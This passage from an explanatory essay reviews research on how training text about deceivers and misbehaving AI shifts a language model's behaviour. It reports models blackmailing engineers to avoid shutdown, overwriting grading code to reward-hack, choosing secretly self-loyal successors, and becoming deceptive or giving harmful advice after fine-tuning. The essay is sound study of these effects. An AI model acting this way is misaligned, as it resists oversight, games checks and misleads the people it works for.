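A weight can represent this. Let *r* be how much a page of deception-heavy non-fiction counts towards the prediction, compared with an average page of anything else. The share that matters is then:

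effective share = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

The table applies this to both ends of the range, again assuming that half the characters in deception-heavy text are liars and that the everyday rate is 0.7 per cent.

| Weight of a deception-heavy page (*r*) | Odds if it is 0.4% of text | Odds if it is 4% of text |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 138 to 1 | 110 to 1 |
| Equal | 110 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
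| Ten times | 37 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

A tenfold error in estimating relevance matters about as much as a tenfold error in estimating the amount of text. Researchers can measure the amount by counting pages, but they have no comparable way to measure relevance.

The DCLM-fasttext filter selects pages whose wording resembles conversations with an AI assistant. After filtering, crime's share of the text rises from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. That share would be expected to fall sharply if writing about crime had little in common with such conversations. The share of news articles falls by more than half, but that of long non-fiction grows by two-thirds. This hints that an assistant's style is no reason to ignore writing about crime. The measure is crude, however, because the filter looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It can detect a clear explanatory style but not whether anyone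 on the page is in a position like an assistant's.

Relevance probably varies between requests. A question about how to stop a tap dripping resembles a post on a repair forum, where nearly everyone means what they say. An assistant that has managed a charity's accounts for months and now has to answer an auditor's questions is in a situation that published stories describe mainly when something has gone wrong. The weight could be far below 1 in the first case and far above it in the second. An average of the two would not be reassuring, because safety researchers worry about the second case.

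Different parts of a page may also influence the model by different amounts. The assistant's usual character resembles reviewers and analysts, so the sincere narrator of a fraud report may affect it more than the fraudster does.

Developers also add text that is much closer to an assistant's work than any of these genres. *Olmo 3* reports training a model on a further 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining run, of which about 14 per cent were questions with answers and 6 per cent were instructions with responses. Together these come to about 20 billion tokens, or a third of 1 per cent of all the text the model had been trained on by then. If a model learns how an assistant behaves mainly from these examples, the amount of true crime in the rest of the corpus may hardly matter.

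But such examples usually show only the request and the answer, with no narrator to explain what the assistant wanted. The model may have to infer that from what it has read about people.

Reports about AI systems that deceived their developers could help to fill it too. They describe a situation closer to the assistant's than any biography of a spy does. They are probably a tiny part of any corpus, but if they made up 0.01 per cent of the text and each page counted a thousand times as much as an average page, their effective share would be about 9 per cent, more than twice the highest estimate for all deception-heavy non-fiction on the web.

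## What experiments show about training on accounts of bad conduct

The effect of an account of a deceiver on a language model is hard to judge from the text alone, but researchers can measure it by changing the model's training data and testing how the model then behaves. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on true crime, espionage history or fraud reporting. The closest experiments varied abusive forum posts, text about misbehaving AI systems, and invented stories about people who give harmful advice.

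### Changing what a model reads about AI

A model trained on many accounts of disloyal AI systems might learn to predict that an AI assistant will be disloyal, and behave that way when a developer gives it that role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" describes a system whose aims or conduct differ from what its developers intended.

In the main test of the idea, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. Four versions differed in what they read about AI:

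- The unfiltered model read the text as it was.
- The filtered model read the same text without any document that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The list, which ranged from "HAL 9000" to the names of AI companies, flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems choose a misaligned action.
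- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AI systems that choose the aligned action, often after considering the other one.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly faithful to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents did not cover. Afterwards they gave every model the same post-training and asked the questions again. They also tried adding the misaligned documents only late in training.

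| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers before post-training (held-out questions) | After post-training (held-out questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% (40%) | 35% (29%) |
| Almost nothing | 31% (22%) | 31% (25%) |
| Extra misaligned AIs throughout | 51% (40%) | 27% (19%) |
| Extra aligned AIs throughout | 9% (6%) | 13% (10%) |
| Extra misaligned AIs in midtraining only | 67% (60%) | 45% (38%) |
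| Extra misaligned AIs in a short final stage | 74% (68%) | 46% (39%) |

Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when told to play a particular character. It resembles the prior odds in the argument for sincerity, except that it describes actions rather than kinds of character. The experiment shows that training text can shift the alignment prior.

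The aligned documents had a much larger effect than the misaligned ones. On the matched questions before post-training, the aligned documents produced a gain of about 3 bits, while the misaligned ones produced a loss of about a third of a bit. The misaligned documents made no difference to the held-out questions unless they came late in training. This is probably because the web already contained plenty about AI going wrong but few detailed accounts of an AI resisting temptation. If the same holds for accounts of people, more books about embezzlers would change a model little, while detailed accounts of treasurers who could have stolen and didn't might change it a good deal. But the researchers had about 2,800 documents of each kind written for every matched question, and those documents were closer to an assistant's work than any biography of a treasurer is.

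The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI, yet it still gave misaligned answers to 31 per cent of the matched questions. Some of those answers may have come from what it had learned about people, possibly including liars. Others may have been guesses, since choosing at random would give misaligned answers 50 per cent of the time, and the experiment can't show which were which.

### Bad examples that made correction easier

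After post-training, the model that had read extra misaligned documents throughout gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered data. The gap widened when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, with rates of 21 and 34 per cent. Self-fulfilling misalignment would have produced the opposite result.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li, Chen and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the forum's share in steps from zero to 25 per cent. Then they had each model continue a set of passages,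 some of them abusive, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here works like adding a persona vector, except that it pushes the model away from a trait, toxicity. Weak steering hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, but strong steering noticeably worsened their predictions. The benefit of the forum posts peaked at about 10 per cent and then shrank.

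Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so some of their representations must overlap. For each concept, the researchers measured the greatest overlap between the direction that represents it and any other concept's direction, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for indistinguishable. In a toy model with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept overlapped more than the others, and the overlap fell as the concept became more common in training. On this account, if a model was trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps more with those of other concepts, so a developer who suppresses toxicity also suppresses those concepts.

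Non-fiction about liars might likewise give a model a cleaner concept of deceit, which developers could then detect or suppress. Accounts of exposed frauds suit this purpose because the writer labels the lies. The comparison with toxicity is imperfect, however, because software can spot an abusive post from its wording, while a swindler's reassuring letter reads like an honest one. A developer who cannot tell which answers are deceitful does not know what to correct. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

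Timing also matters, because a model that read the same kind of misaligned documents only near the end of training turned out worse than the unfiltered model. Most writing about human liars is scattered through pretraining, as in the reassuring case, but a developer who saved a library of crime books for midtraining would be closer to the worrying one. This distinction rests on a single training run per condition. The misaligned model's rate of misalignment also dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples stayed the same, and the researchers have no good explanation.

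### Larger models and longer training

Small models answering multiple-choice questions differ greatly from a commercial assistant, so OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on a similar amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding.

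On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation, both copies trained on extra text did as well as the third or better, and the copy trained on misaligned text did best on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of text about misalignment may make failures more salient, so that a model learns good behaviour faster. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

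Anthropic got a more encouraging result with a different kind of document. In 2025 it had reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when Claude had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

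To change what a pretrained model expects of AIs, researchers trained it on stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The stories did not target blackmail, but they reduced misconduct in the tests. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

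The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI's documents described what an AI chose in a series of situations, while Anthropic's gave a fuller account of a character and its reasons. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, long stories about virtuous AIs worked much less well than dense documents about specific choices, perhaps because so much of a story is plot and scenery. If that is right, a 300-page book about a spy may teach a model less about spying per page than a government case summary does.

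In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as either prone to reward hacking or free of it. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task by defeating its purpose. The documents contained no worked examples. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on documents that described Claude as prone to it, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on those that described Claude as free of it. One of the smaller models showed no rise.

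More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, including an increase in deceptive behaviour. In a further test, Hu and colleagues trained models until they showed very little sign of seeking reward for its own sake, then put them in an environment that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, and those trained on text saying that Claude cheated showed far more reward-seeking reasoning. Good behaviour after post-training is therefore weak evidence that the earlier text no longer affects the model.

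### Stories about people

All of those documents were about AI. *Story Imprinting* comes closest to an experiment on human deceit, though its stories were invented. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 scenes in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the scenes, or 1.7 per cent, the person seeking advice becomes insulting, and the adviser starts giving subtly harmful suggestions in the same friendly tone. The adviser is two-faced, as a mole is, but for minutes rather than years.

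The finished assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless scenes did so in 0.9 per cent of conversations with insults. The test topics were new, so the assistant had not simply memorised bad advice. In one example, it sensibly explained why a kitchen circuit breaker kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

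A second experiment varied what the narrator revealed about a character's private feelings. The character, an adviser, helped colleagues with spreadsheets competently and without complaint. One version hinted through posture and gesture that the adviser liked the work, and another that the adviser disliked it. A model trained on the version where the adviser liked the work later chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the version where the adviser disliked it and 43 per cent for neutral narration. The assistant had taken on the attitude that the narrator gave the adviser. In accounts of fraud, the narrator likewise conveys attitudes that the character hides.

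Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. In the tests with arbitrary quirks, such as talking about bees, the assistant took up a helpful adviser's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and a dismissive adviser's in about 10 per cent. It also took up a sincere adviser's quirk more often than that of a saboteur who only seemed helpful, which is the most relevant comparison for the sincerity advantage. But it had learned both quirks, and it showed the saboteur's when instructed to play a saboteur. Characters with links to elite universities were also more influential, at 49.6 per cent against 21.7 per cent, so Philby, who studied at Cambridge, would have more influence than liars without such links.

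These results make it harder to dismiss human liars as irrelevant to an AI. Still, the training was brief and concentrated, and the stories were very different from a library of court reports. The saboteur in a typical book also gets caught and condemned, and the experiments did not test how that changes the effect.

Training an assistant to advise people on their dilemmas can also improve its own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users were tempted to break rules and Claude helped them think it through. This reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resisted temptation.

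A direct test would be affordable, since *Alignment Pretraining* estimates that training one of its models from scratch cost about $35,000. Researchers could remove accounts of exposed deceivers from one corpus, add more to a second, and add accounts of ordinary honest people in the same jobs to a third, then have each model manage a charity's books under light supervision. They would need to run the experiment because a dataset's effects are hard to predict from reading it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that leading models do poorly when simply asked to predict whether a dataset will make another model misaligned. Their own method did well above chance, but they consider it too unreliable to guide the choice of training data.

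### When one bad act implies others

Emergent misalignment suggests that accounts of bad conduct may also affect what a model infers from its later training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a control from the original insecure-code experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which training on insecure code framed as educational did not make models misbehave more broadly. Enkhbayar's warning labels, however, did not stop a model from copying insecure code. The two findings are compatible if a benign explanation changes what a model infers about the person writing the code but not whether the model learns to write such code.

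Training on bad examples can also make models less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models trained on severely incorrect medical advice scored 34.5 per cent for deception on one benchmark, compared with 22.2 per cent for models trained on ordinary medical advice. Training on subtly insecure code raised the rate of strategic deception from 23.7 to 43.2 per cent. Some results showed less deception, including one for models trained on faulty mathematics. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), training data with as little as 1 per cent misaligned samples can reduce honest behaviour by more than 20 per cent.

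Resolution, an alignment research group, traces such effects to behaviours that appear together in pretraining text, much as Marks and colleagues do. The best evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who produced emergent misalignment by letting a model cheat in realistic training environments. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their explanation that pretraining had taught the model to associate cheating with misalignment. Adding one line that told the model cheating was acceptable broke the association. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that documents written in the style of pretraining text also broke it.

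Non-fiction about liars could strengthen the same kind of association. People whose petty deceits reach print were often hiding something worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100 people who pad an expense claim is an embezzler, but half of those written about are. A model trained on these accounts would treat a padded claim as a sign of deep dishonesty. If a developer's scoring then accidentally rewarded a small lie, that model would be more likely to become like the embezzler than one trained on accounts of ordinary people telling fibs. The sincerity advantage could then shrink during post-training, even if the prior odds had been excellent.

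Additional training on documents about good AI systems may not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether such documents protected a model from it and found that they did not.

### Factual reports of deceptive AI

Factual writing about AI deceit is a young genre made up of developers' disclosures, safety papers and news stories. Like crime reporting, it covers misconduct more than ordinary good behavior. Researchers and journalists write about an assistant that tries to blackmail an engineer, even a fictional one, but rarely about one that files ten thousand invoices correctly.

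The study by Hu and colleagues shows this selection on a small scale. On simple programming tasks, the model trained on text describing Claude as a cheat tried to overwrite the code that graded it in 0.09 per cent of cases, about one in 1,100. One of the three sample transcripts in the paper shows such an attempt. Including it is a sensible way to explain a rare behaviour, but a model trained on the paper gets the full text of the attempt without the thousand or so uneventful answers. Safety papers usually state the rate, whereas a biographer of Philby cannot say how many of his colleagues were loyal to the end.

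Exposure selection also applies to deception by AIs. If an AI deceives someone without being caught and people post its answers online, a later model trained on those answers may learn them as examples of sincerity.

Factual accounts of AI misconduct may matter more to an assistant than true crime does, although there are far fewer of them. Assistants copy characters who resemble them, and a report about Claude or ChatGPT describes a character with the same kind of users, tools and watchful developers. Accounts of human wrongdoing are also offset by the many people on the web who speak sincerely for themselves. Accounts of AI misconduct have no similar balance, because long factual accounts of an AI's goals and actions over time exist mainly when something went wrong.

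Some evidence suggests that this literature already influences models. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report signs that earlier papers on deceptive models affected their own model's behaviour in some tests. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose pretraining predated the blackmail study, so the models could not have been trained on accounts of the test.

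It is unclear how much of the influence comes from fact and how much from fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and Kutasov and colleagues point to science fiction in particular. The documents added in *Alignment Pretraining* mixed news articles and research papers with film plots, so that experiment does not separate the effects of fact and fiction.

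One response is to publish less. *consider keeping your threat models private* argues that describing how an AI might cause harm makes that harm more likely once models train on the description. The experiments only partly support this, because training on misaligned documents sometimes left a model better behaved. Secrecy would also keep the information from the people who build safeguards.

Another response is to add good examples, but this also has critics. Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, worries that a capable model will recognise machine-written accounts of virtuous AIs as fabrications, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them. It might then see itself as a child whose parents lied about the world, and come to distrust its makers. Variengien calls the idea speculative. Commenters replied that no experiment supports it, that a model would have little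 reason to single out these documents from all the other synthetic text it reads, and that developers could simply tell the model what the documents are for. They also cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that a source's credibility made little difference to what a model absorbed. Variengien answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in *Alignment Pretraining*.

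One commenter proposed giving more weight to real documents that would make a model more cooperative, but doubted that enough of them exist. Developers could produce more such documents about AI systems. They have records of enormous numbers of uneventful tasks and, with users' permission, could publish plain accounts of some of them, including cases where an assistant could have cut corners but did not. Because these accounts would be true, a model that checked them against the rest of its training data would not discover a deception it might resent.
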